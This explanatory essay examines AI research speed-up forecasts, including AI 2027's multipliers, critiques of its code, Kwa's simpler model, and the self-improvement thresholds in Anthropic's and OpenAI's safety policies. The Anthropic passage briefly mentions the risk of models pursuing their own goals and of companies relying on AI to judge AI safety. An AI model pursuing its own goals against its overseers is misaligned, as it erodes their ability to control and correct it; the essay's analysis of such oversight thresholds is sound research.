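Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but research as a whole only five times as fast, since researchers would still have to wait for experiments and think about what to try next. Faster coding alone wouldn't produce that fivefold gain, which would require coding to take up 81% of a researcher's time. If coding took half, speeding it up a hundredfold would roughly double the pace of research.

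The rest of the gain comes from using faster coding to get more out of the same chips. A company normally spreads its chips over many projects, because chips reserved for one team would sit idle while it wrote code. If code takes almost no time to write, the company can give all its chips to the most valuable project for a while, which Kokotajlo and Lifland think speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They estimate further factors of 1.2 to 2 for running smaller experiments, 1.2 to 2 for catching bugs and stopping runs early, and 1.1 to 1.5 for experiments that test more at once. They then take off up to a fifth because copies of one AI share its blind spots. The product is 5.8, which they lower to 5 and call "just a guess".

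The same method gives 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. They consider this too high and turn to two other methods. One imagines every researcher working 30 times as fast with the same chips, so that each has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. From informal polls, they guess that a researcher with a tenth of the compute would work at 40% of the usual speed, and they extrapolate to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is about 7. (Their formula gives 26%, or nearly 8.) They multiply the 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, then roughly halve the result for lack of diversity, which gives 26.

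The other method takes the software multiplier of about 10 implied by the five AI researchers' answers and multiplies it by the same 2.5 to get 24. Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised at how closely the two methods agreed, and settled on 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both methods use the 2.5. That figure comes from asking eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25, and 2.5 is half of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

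The two highest multipliers depend on the same small survey. When the question covered only "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, the median answer was 3.25. A superintelligent AI researcher is two steps of this size above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. Superintelligence is another 1.25 double steps away, which would be a factor of 18, but AI 2027 reduces this to 8 to account for expected diminishing returns.

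The survey asked about differences between people, and nobody has observed whether the same ratios hold above the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that research ability among humans has a long upper tail with no sign of a ceiling, so it would be a coincidence if the best person alive were close to the limit. That is a good argument that ability can go higher, but we can't infer from it how much higher. They say they put little effort into finding where the multiplier levels off, since the story would be much the same if it stopped at 1,000.

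### Crossing a gap

Kokotajlo and Lifland shorten the human-only time for each gap with a rising multiplier. Their main text has it interpolated "over time", and a footnote adds that the interpolation is exponential, which doesn't settle whether it grows with calendar time or with progress. If it grows with progress from m₀ to m₁, then

calendar time = human-only time × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) ÷ ln(m₁/m₀)

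Kokotajlo and Lifland don't print this formula or the two middle columns of the next table. Both are fresh calculations from their inputs.

| Gap | Human-only time | Time at the opening multiplier | Time with a rising multiplier | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to AI researcher | 4 years | 9.6 months | 4.8 months | 0.3 years (3.6 months) |
| AI researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 9.1 months | 3.6 months | 0.3 years (3.6 months) |
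| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 4.6 months | 1.9 months | 0.16 years (1.9 months) |

In the second gap, the multiplier reaches 79 after half of the 19 years of progress. The first half takes 2.7 months and the second takes less than one month, so the total is far below the nine months it would take at the opening rate. The published medians fit a multiplier that grows exponentially with progress. If it grew exponentially with calendar time instead, this gap would take 2.3 months and the last one 1.4. The first row differs because the forecast gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, in which case the gap takes no time. Allowing for that lowers the median to about four months, which rounds to 0.3 years.

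The published medians for the three gaps between milestones add up to about nine months, but the forecast's median for the whole path to superintelligence is 13 months. The total is longer because each gap has a small chance of taking very long, and one slow gap is enough to delay its arrival.

Because the gaps between milestones are estimated separately, the multiplier's growth rate changes abruptly where they meet. The multiplier doubles about every 25 days just before the superhuman AI researcher arrives and every 84 days just afterwards, because a fivefold rise over four human-only years is followed by a tenfold rise over 19. Kokotajlo and Lifland give no reason to expect this slowdown, which is a side effect of the separate estimates.

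### How long humans alone would take

The four-year estimate for the first gap combines several possibilities. Besides the 15% chance of no gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 25% chance that the AI only needs new training environments, which people could build in about two years. They give a 30% chance that training the missing skills requires more compute than the company has, so better algorithms must first reduce the amount needed, and a 30% chance that it requires a scientific advance. They guess about five years for each of the last two cases.

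For the second gap, AI 2027 assumes that AI matches the company's median researcher after a total of 10 years of research at the 2025 rate, and that humans would need 5 more years to get from there to the superhuman AI researcher. Those 5 years increase total research by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is twice as large by definition, and AI 2027 assumes that each doubling of total research improves AI researchers by the same factor. Total research therefore has to grow by a factor of 1.5 squared, from 15 years to about 34, an increase of about 19 years.

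This calculation is very sensitive to the five-year estimate, for which the forecast gives an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. One year leads to 2.3 years for the next gap and 25 years leads to almost 400, close to the published interval of 2.3 to 380 years. With the multiplier rising from 25 to 250, that becomes 13 days to six years of calendar time, so the median of 3.6 months is not very informative on its own. (The forecast prints the upper end as 56 years, apparently a slip, since its table of dates ends in 2034.) For the last gap, the human-only interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the simulation treats the multipliers as certain. Halving the multipliers at both ends of a gap would double the time needed to cross it.

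Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated that the second gap would take humans only 11.5 years without AI's help, but a full year with it. Dividing one median by the other is inexact, but it suggests an average multiplier of about 12, less than half the 25 that Kokotajlo and Lifland use for the start of the gap. The two groups disagree more about the speed-up than about the difficulty of the work.

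The assumptions behind the 19 years also imply returns to research, r, of about 4, although here r counts doublings in the value of AI labour. Davidson's median was 1.2, even after he doubled his starting figure to allow for gains in capability. Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling is too little, because better algorithms can lead to abilities that older methods wouldn't reach with any amount of compute, just as Magnus Carlsen wouldn't catch up with the best chess programs if he studied for billions of years. They admit that such gains are hard to measure. They also keep r constant across the gap, while in Forethought's simulation it falls with every doubling. The constant r is one reason why *AI 2027* has progress accelerating all the way to superintelligence.

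The multipliers look less extreme when compared with the past pace of progress. Getting from the superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes 114 human-only years, which raises total research from 15 years to 129, or about three doublings. If a company's research input grew 1.6-fold a year, the rate Kwa's figures give for growth in compute alone, three doublings would take somewhat under five years without any help from AI. In the forecast they take about five and a half months. On this rough conversion, software would improve about ten times as fast as before on average, while the official multiplier rises from 25 to 2,000. The conversion depends on a quick estimate of ten years of research at the start, and the ratio would be lower if staff had been growing too.

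### Speed-ups before the superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supports the starting date of March 2027. It uses two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder will arrive. The first extends the trend in METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate, from 15 minutes in early 2025 to the length a superhuman coder would need, which Lifland puts at ten years of work and Jurkovic at a month and a half. The second starts from the date when AI matches the best experts on the research problems in RE-Bench, then adds time for AI to close the gaps between such tests and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback.

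Both methods estimate how many months of progress remain at the 2024 pace, then shorten that time to account for AI tools speeding up the work. Lifland and Jurkovic start the software multiplier at about 1.1 and let it grow exponentially with the work completed until it reaches its value at the superhuman coder. Lifland's median for that value is 8.5 and Jurkovic's is 5.5, both higher than the 5 in the takeoff forecast. They assume that software supplied half of progress in 2024, so they average the software multiplier with a constant 1 for compute. With Lifland's median, the overall multiplier is 4.75 when the superhuman coder arrives.

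The code contained a mistake in this step. Lifland and Jurkovic had meant to apply exponential growth only to the part of the multiplier above one, but the program applied it to the whole multiplier. Halfway from 1.1 to 8.5, this gave a multiplier of 3.06 instead of 1.87. With these central values, 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace would take 31 months in the program instead of the intended 39. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the mistake shifted their median date by about nine months. The same mistake would hardly affect the takeoff forecast, because the multiplier there starts at 5 and most of it is above one. The gap from 25 to 250 takes 3.6 months under either rule.

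With Lifland's inputs, the original median was August 2027 for the time-horizon method and December 2028 for the other method. His overall forecast, which also allowed for factors outside the models, had a median of 2030, and Jurkovic's had a median of 2028. The scenario's date of March 2027 was earlier than all of these, though 2027 was among the most likely single years in both methods. In May 2025 Lifland revised the models, mainly to account better for diminishing returns to research, and the two methods' medians moved to February 2029 and March 2030.

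### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, limits how much a process can gain from speeding up only some of its steps. If a step that takes 10% of the time can't be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, a post from April 2025, applies this to the scenario. Building better models involves many kinds of work, and if AI remains poor at a few of them, those few will limit overall progress enough to rule out multipliers of 25 or 250, however fast the rest becomes.

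Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can reduce how much of a research step is needed, even if it can't make the step itself faster. Suppose researchers spend half their time choosing experiments and half carrying them out, and AI only helps with the choosing. If the experiments stay the same, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a doubling. But if AI also picks experiments that are each three times as informative, the company needs only a third as many, and research can go six times as fast. They make a similar argument about data from human workers, which they expect synthetic data to largely replace. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one of the scenario's authors maintained that the analysis "stands firm" and already allows for bottlenecks, but acknowledged being very uncertain.

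The reply's logic is sound, but the high multipliers then depend on how much better AI can get at choosing experiments, and the evidence for that is the survey of eight people. A two-month training run also still limits the pace of progress, unless researchers can learn the same thing from a shorter one.

The definitions answer another part of the objection. An AI counts as a superhuman AI researcher only if it does the best researcher's whole job 30 times as fast, so no part of the research labour still proceeds at human speed. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the objector accepted that the first post had misunderstood this milestone, but still found the very high speed-ups hard to believe. The objection applies better to the time between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher. If the last few skills are much harder for AI than the others,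 four human-only years may be far too few, and the company would spend longer at a multiplier not much above 5.

### titotal's critique

The most detailed criticism of the timelines model is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), published in June 2025 by a pseudonymous computational physicist who had gone through the code. titotal objects most strongly to the curve that Lifland and Jurkovic use for time horizons that grow faster than exponentially, a case which each of them gave a probability of at least 40%. On this curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or a nanosecond. titotal found no good reason for the 10% and pointed out that the original model used a fixed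 value for it, although few inputs matter more. At 8%, the time horizon would become infinite after 56 months instead of 45.

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's past data. Both matched it about equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. With only 11 data points, the past couldn't decide between them.

Another test ran the model backwards. Its rule for AI's help with research implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. Titotal also noticed that the second method's simulation never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. It used the forecasters' own estimates of when AI would match the best experts, and Lifland said that the curve had informed those estimates.

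*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, attributes the poor fit to the past largely to the interpolation mistake. The multiplier was meant to level off at one as the model ran backwards, but the faulty program let it fall below one. The forecasters had paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding problems. Together, the corrections, including a few of the forecasters' own, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

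They kept faster-than-exponential growth and now thought it deserved more weight. On METR's human-based measure, AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such AI is possible with finite effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also expected later doublings to be easier, because very long tasks all draw on the same skills of planning and correcting mistakes. In response to the nanosecond example, they said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how hard it is to double the horizon depends on how capable the AI already is.

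These are reasonable arguments for growth that eventually speeds up, but they don't show when the speedup will start to matter or how much each doubling should shorten. Lifland tried to estimate this from his own experience with coding projects. He found that each doubling gets about 7% easier between tasks that take hours and tasks that take weeks, and 30% easier between weeks and years. He concluded that the curve is too aggressive for short tasks relative to long ones, but kept it because he found no better curve that was equally simple.

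titotal's broader complaint was that nobody should make important decisions on the strength of a model with so little theory or data behind it. The forecasters answered that people have to make such decisions anyway, and that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. In December 2025 they also added a disclaimer to both the takeoff and the timelines forecasts. It states that each "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and is highly uncertain, and that they see no way around this because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. At the end of that month they replaced both forecasts with a single model in which the rate of progress rises continuously.

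## 2024 to 2026: speed multiples as safety thresholds and forecasting questions

The multiples in AI companies' safety policies are much smaller than the 25, 250 and 2,000 at issue in the dispute over *AI 2027*. Anthropic has tied some of its precautions to a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and OpenAI has tied some to a fivefold increase. Both companies worry that at such speeds new risks could appear faster than they can find and deal with them. Each company writes its own policy and decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold, so the wording of the thresholds matters a lot.

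### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the October 2024 version added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 the company split this into two thresholds, one for fully automating entry-level AI research and one for causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". If a model crossed the entry-level threshold, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how the company had reduced them. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective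 than it would like.

Later that month, version 3.0 of the policy described the acceleration threshold as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which means doubling the overall pace of progress relative to that period. Some readers pointed out that the wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic reworded the threshold to clarify that it meant the pace of AI capabilities as a whole. On Redwood Research's formula, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress by only about 30%.

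Under the version effective July 8, 2026, Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires that progress reach a certain speed and that the acceleration be linked to AI.

Anthropic's speed condition is that "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The rate must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect if AI did not contribute significantly to research and "the fastest rate of extended progress" it has observed without such contributions. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a baseline year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double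 the rate, it would grow about 81-fold in a year.

The attribution condition is that "it is plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research" or engineering. Acceleration from growth in staff, compute or general productivity doesn't count. The trend must also seem likely to cause even greater acceleration if it continues. "Plausible" is a low standard of proof, and the word "expect" means Anthropic doesn't have to wait for a full year of doubled progress.

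Ideas might become so much harder to find that AI doubles the pace of research but only keeps overall progress at its old rate. Anthropic revised the policy in July partly to settle this case, and decided that it doesn't count. It reasoned that whatever is slowing the rest of research could keep cancelling out AI's contribution, so there would be no particular reason to expect acceleration.

That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development more and more. But a company in this position might depend on AI for most of its research, including the research it uses to judge whether its models are safe. It would cross Anthropic's threshold only once its models could replace the entire research staff.

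The July baseline may also be stricter than the one in version 3.0, because it uses the fastest period of past progress. For example, if the fastest three generations had improved 1.5 times as quickly as the 2018 to 2024 average, doubling that pace would mean progressing at three times the average. Anthropic doesn't specify an index of aggregate capabilities and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It nonetheless told prospective investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra.

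Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically stop development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

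For AI at this level, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own and that neither its employees nor outside attackers, including those backed by major states, could use them to cause one. Anthropic's own plans are more modest and include ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and regular public reports on risk. If a report covers models past the threshold and the public version leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must assess the full text.

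Anthropic also promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. This delay lasts until Anthropic can show that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker.

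### OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they had in 2024. This level doesn't convert easily into a speed multiple, because an extra assistant doesn't make a researcher twice as fast. OpenAI requires stricter security controls for models that reach High.

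OpenAI's Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, shown by either of two indicators. One is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The other is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the advance from o1 to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks for the same advance in 2024. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

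| Threshold | Quantity measured | Baseline | Multiple | Required duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | AI progress | 2018 to 2024 | 2 | One year |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Aggregate AI capabilities | Expected pace without significant AI help, and fastest past pace without it over at least three model generations | 2 against both | None stated; a forecast is enough |
| OpenAI, High | Help given to each researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | None; equivalent to one engineer each | None stated |
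| OpenAI, Critical (speed indicator) | Time needed for a generational improvement | 2024 | 5 | Several months |

A fivefold overall pace requires far more labour uplift than a doubling, about 34 compared with 5.3 on Redwood Research's formula. The 34 is very rough because the formula is meant for moderate speed-ups. OpenAI's baseline may also be faster than Anthropic's. If progress in 2024 was already quicker than the average since 2018, five times the 2024 pace is more than five times the average that Anthropic used in February 2026. OpenAI's promise, to halt, is the stronger one, but it therefore applies much later.

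*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* contrasts OpenAI's multiple with Anthropic's and calls OpenAI's Critical threshold too permissive and impossible to measure. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one release with another, or state how long "several months" is. The post also objects that OpenAI certifies its own result, and notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without outside evaluators.

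The complaint about timing seems right for the speed indicator. If "several months" means three, a company moving at five times the 2024 pace would make as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace before it could confirm crossing the threshold. Anthropic avoids this delay by allowing a forecast to count, though forecasts are easier to dispute.

The post proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that a model has a time horizon of two months at a 50% success rate. This would be clearer, but evaluators would need far longer tasks than those behind METR's original trend. It would also replace a limit on the speed of progress with a limit on what a model can do. A model could have a two-month horizon without research having accelerated fivefold, and forecasters disagree about how closely the two are related.

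OpenAI first classified a released model as High for self-improvement in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold and GPT-6.2 Sol does not, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reported. OpenAI calls Astra the first model it has deployed externally at this level, so the models in its October 7 system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), must have fallen short of it. A model used only inside the company could still have reached High earlier. A Polish press report, Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, adds that the version of GPT-6.2 for ordinary chat in ChatGPT, dated November 23, also meets the High threshold.

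The rating isn't a measurement of faster progress. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists the five tests OpenAI used:

- finding out why OpenAI's own experiments had failed
- writing faster programs for its chips
- shortening the training of a small language model
- improving a model that had already been trained
- competing on machine-learning problems

According to thezvi, Astra made a huge jump in training the small model, and the tests are good enough when combined with experience from internal use. But the tests measure skill at set tasks, while High is defined by how much a model helps the company's researchers, so OpenAI has to use judgement to infer that help from the test results. Astra and Sol score very close together on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, even though only Astra reached High, and thezvi couldn't tell whether the scores were above the previous trend.

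### A forecast of threefold acceleration

In August 2025 METR published a pilot study on how likely such an acceleration was and what might follow from it. With the Forecasting Research Institute, it surveyed eight people it called experts, who had experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, who had excellent records in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it did from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024. Six years of progress would then take two, an overall multiplier of three relative to the 2018 to 2024 pace. If effective compute grew ninefold in a normal year, as in Anthropic's example, it would have to grow more than 500,000-fold in those two years.

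The multiplier has to average three over the whole period, so a brief peak isn't enough. A pace that doubles every year would have to start at about 1.4 and end at about 5.6 to qualify. The acceleration can come from any cause, including automated research or a large enough increase in spending on chips. Both groups thought a big acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, though, and expected improvements made after a model's main training run to be the most likely to speed up.

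The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked how the estimates would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. METR took this as a sign that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement, but nearly all of the change came from the superforecasters. The experts' half-point rise means little in a group of eight. The experts put the chance above 50% only in a scenario where a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even then. Neither group changed its estimates much when asked to suppose that AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many already expected this by 2027.

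The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, using indicators such as global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained. The superforecasters doubted that AI would cause such events, citing physical and technical barriers and the likelihood that people would intervene.

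Part of this gap may have arisen because participants understood the question's terms differently. METR found signs of this in their written explanations, despite the detailed definitions. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration implied artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. Participants may therefore have been imagining quite different AI systems when they estimated the risk of disaster after an acceleration.

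The definition also left a lot to judgement. METR defined growth in effective compute as how much more compute developers would have needed to match the later model with the earlier model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. No single benchmark can compare models that far apart, so METR imagined a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value. METR also described the speed-up informally as fitting the roughly three years of progress from before ChatGPT to GPT-5 into each year. If progress in those years was faster than the average from 2018 to 2024, a participant who had this comparison in mind was estimating the chance of a larger acceleration than the formal question required.

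METR calls the results only suggestive. One of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and the group wasn't representative of AI researchers. Answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing a few participants could have changed the medians considerably.

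## December 2025 to August 2026: models in which the rate rises continuously

METR's survey asked whether the rate of progress would ever triple for two years. Forecasting dates also requires modeling how the rate rises to that level. The *AI 2027* forecasts drew a curve between guessed multipliers at a few milestones. The same group, the AI Futures Project, replaced them with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which uses one set of equations from the present to superintelligence. It calculates the rate at each moment from how capable AI is and how many people and chips the company has.

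### How the model works

A company improves its software by running experiments, which take coding labour to build and compute to run. How much the company learns also depends on its research taste. In outline:

experiments = [a × (coding labour)^ρ + (1 − a) × (experiment compute)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

research output = experiments × average value of an experiment

Here a is the weight of labour, and ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. According to Kwa's summary of the model, the median for ρ is −0.15, which makes labour and compute slight complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. If they had equal weight, unlimited labour could raise the number of experiments at most about a hundredfold. This is a middle position in the dispute over compute bottlenecks.

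In the model, AI raises research output by doing a growing share of the coding and by improving research taste, which makes each experiment more valuable. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. By default the curve levels off at 105%, so AI reaches 100% at a finite level of capability. Coding tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so automating half of them multiplies coding labour by at most about 2.8, compared with 8 in Davidson's 2023 model.

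More research output improves software, though each gain takes more research than the last. Better software raises effective compute, which determines how much coding the AI can do next and how good its taste is. Compute and human staff follow projected paths, so the feedback runs only through software.

The equations don't determine how much effective compute full automation of coding requires. In December the forecasters estimated this from METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate. They extended the trend and guessed which horizon would correspond to an automated coder (AC), an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo guessed a horizon of three years of work.

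After the AC, further coding help matters less and less because experiments are waiting for chips. The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), depends mainly on research taste, and so does the speed of progress after it. Kokotajlo and colleagues ask whether better taste alone could make successive doublings of AI's software speed-up come faster and faster, with no extra compute or coding help. They combine three quantities:

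- how much more valuable a top researcher's experiments are than a median researcher's
- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows
- how quickly new ideas get harder to find

With median inputs, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, so taste alone would not sustain acceleration. The inputs are uncertain enough that doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. In *AI 2027*, each doubling took roughly 30% less time than the one before. Most of the change comes from the estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, which the forecasters based on how fast AI had moved through the human range on other skills. Those speeds were measured, but it is a guess that taste will improve as those skills did.

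### Why full coding automation moved back

To compare the models, the AI Futures Project set every input to its median and checked the date each model gave for the superhuman coder of *AI 2027*, a slightly stronger milestone than the AC. The old time-horizon model gave January 2027 if horizons grew faster than exponentially and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model gave December 2031, about five years later than the first date and three years later than the second. The forecasters broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

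| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiment compute becomes a separate input | 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years came from new evidence that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from building the model differently.

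The two-year item has two causes. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled research output, software would also progress twice as fast permanently, which isn't true if ideas get harder to find. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up progress between 2025 and the superhuman coder. About half of that overestimate came from the interpolation mistake in the code, and the other half came from choosing an optimistic curve.

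The forecasters' own estimates changed less than the model's. Lifland's median had already been 2030 for the superhuman coder and was now mid-2032 for the AC, about a year and a half later than the new model's estimate with his inputs. His later date allowed for unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median of late 2029, although he felt intuitively that AI was less than five years from the AC.

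Kokotajlo's date for the AC also depended heavily on how horizons were assumed to grow. Exponential growth, with his other inputs unchanged, moved the date five years later, to 2034. Exponential growth with a doubling time of about four months, closer to the recent trend, gave 2030.

### Kwa's simpler model

The original model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Kwa published a model with eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He objected most to the original model's use of time horizons. Changing only the parameter that controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier could move the predicted date of the AC from 2028 to 2049, and he thought time horizons were too poorly defined to settle that parameter's value.

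His model has two equations. The pace of software progress, which is the yearly growth rate of software efficiency S, is

growth rate of S = R ÷ S^β, where R = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

R is research output, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating 99% multiplies the effective labour by 100. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The automated share follows

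f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ CS)^v)

where CS is effective compute, E is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v measures how quickly capability turns into automation.

Kwa assumed that AI never automates everything, that automated tasks can't make up for the ones still done by people, and that capabilities don't get the extra acceleration some forecasters expect from time horizons. He considered these assumptions conservative. He also left out research taste as a separate skill, so the model covers the approach to automated research but not what happens afterwards. One simplification works in the other direction, because it lets labour and compute replace each other somewhat more easily than in the AI Futures Model.

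In Kwa's model, software efficiency is growing fivefold a year in January 2026, and AI does between a quarter and half of research tasks. Human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. The median date for more than 99% automation is late 2032 according to the note's summary and mid-2032 according to its list of results. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the work and put little weight on the exact year.

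The date is most sensitive to β and v. Within Kwa's range for v, raising the automated share from 50% to 73% requires a 4.5-fold to 67-fold gain in effective compute. Only slow automation combined with a high β pushes the median past 2036. He concluded that in any reasonable model, superhuman AI researchers would arrive before then unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. But he couldn't test the model on past data, because AI did so little research before 2025, and its results agree with those of the AI Futures Model partly because it draws on that model.

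### More research output, little change of pace

By 2035, research output in Kwa's simulations is 300 to 3,000 times as high as at the start. Even so, his charts show software growing more slowly than exponentially, which means that its pace is falling.

Both can be true under his first equation. Suppose research output rises a thousandfold while software becomes 100,000 times as efficient. If β is 0.6, near the middle of his range, each further 1% gain in efficiency takes 100,000^0.6, or 1,000, times as much research as before, so the extra output is just enough to keep the old pace. At a β of 0.3 the pace would be about 32 times the original, and at 0.9 about a thirtieth of it.

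Most runs of the simulation end with software between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient as at the start. At the opening rate of fivefold a year, gains of that size would take 4.3 to 10 years. The simulation takes about nine years, so software progresses at an average of roughly 0.5 to 1.1 times its January 2026 pace. (The note's list of results gives 100 million as the upper end, which would raise the upper multiple to about 1.3.) A forecast of 99% automation and a thousandfold research output is therefore compatible with no lasting speed-up over the recent past, though progress without AI would have been slower still.

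Automation also accounts for less of the extra output than compute growth does. With exponents from the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21, so going from 50% to 99% automation raises research output only 2.3-fold, while three years of compute growth at 2.6-fold a year raise it sevenfold. The result would be quite different with the larger labour exponent of 0.5 that Forethought used, or if superhuman research taste made each experiment far more valuable.

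In this model, permanently doubling research output speeds up software progress only temporarily. The pace doubles at first and then drifts back to where it would have been. In the long run, software ends up ahead by a factor of 2^(1/β), or fourfold if β is 0.5. If software would otherwise improve fivefold a year, a fourfold gain is a lead of about ten months. Progress stays at twice its old pace only if research output itself keeps growing faster.

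### The updates of April and August 2026

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reversed part of the delay. Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had stayed on the fast trend in METR's time horizons, so the forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he required for an AC from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With steady four-month doublings, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, although it reflects a judgement about what an AC needs, not faster progress.

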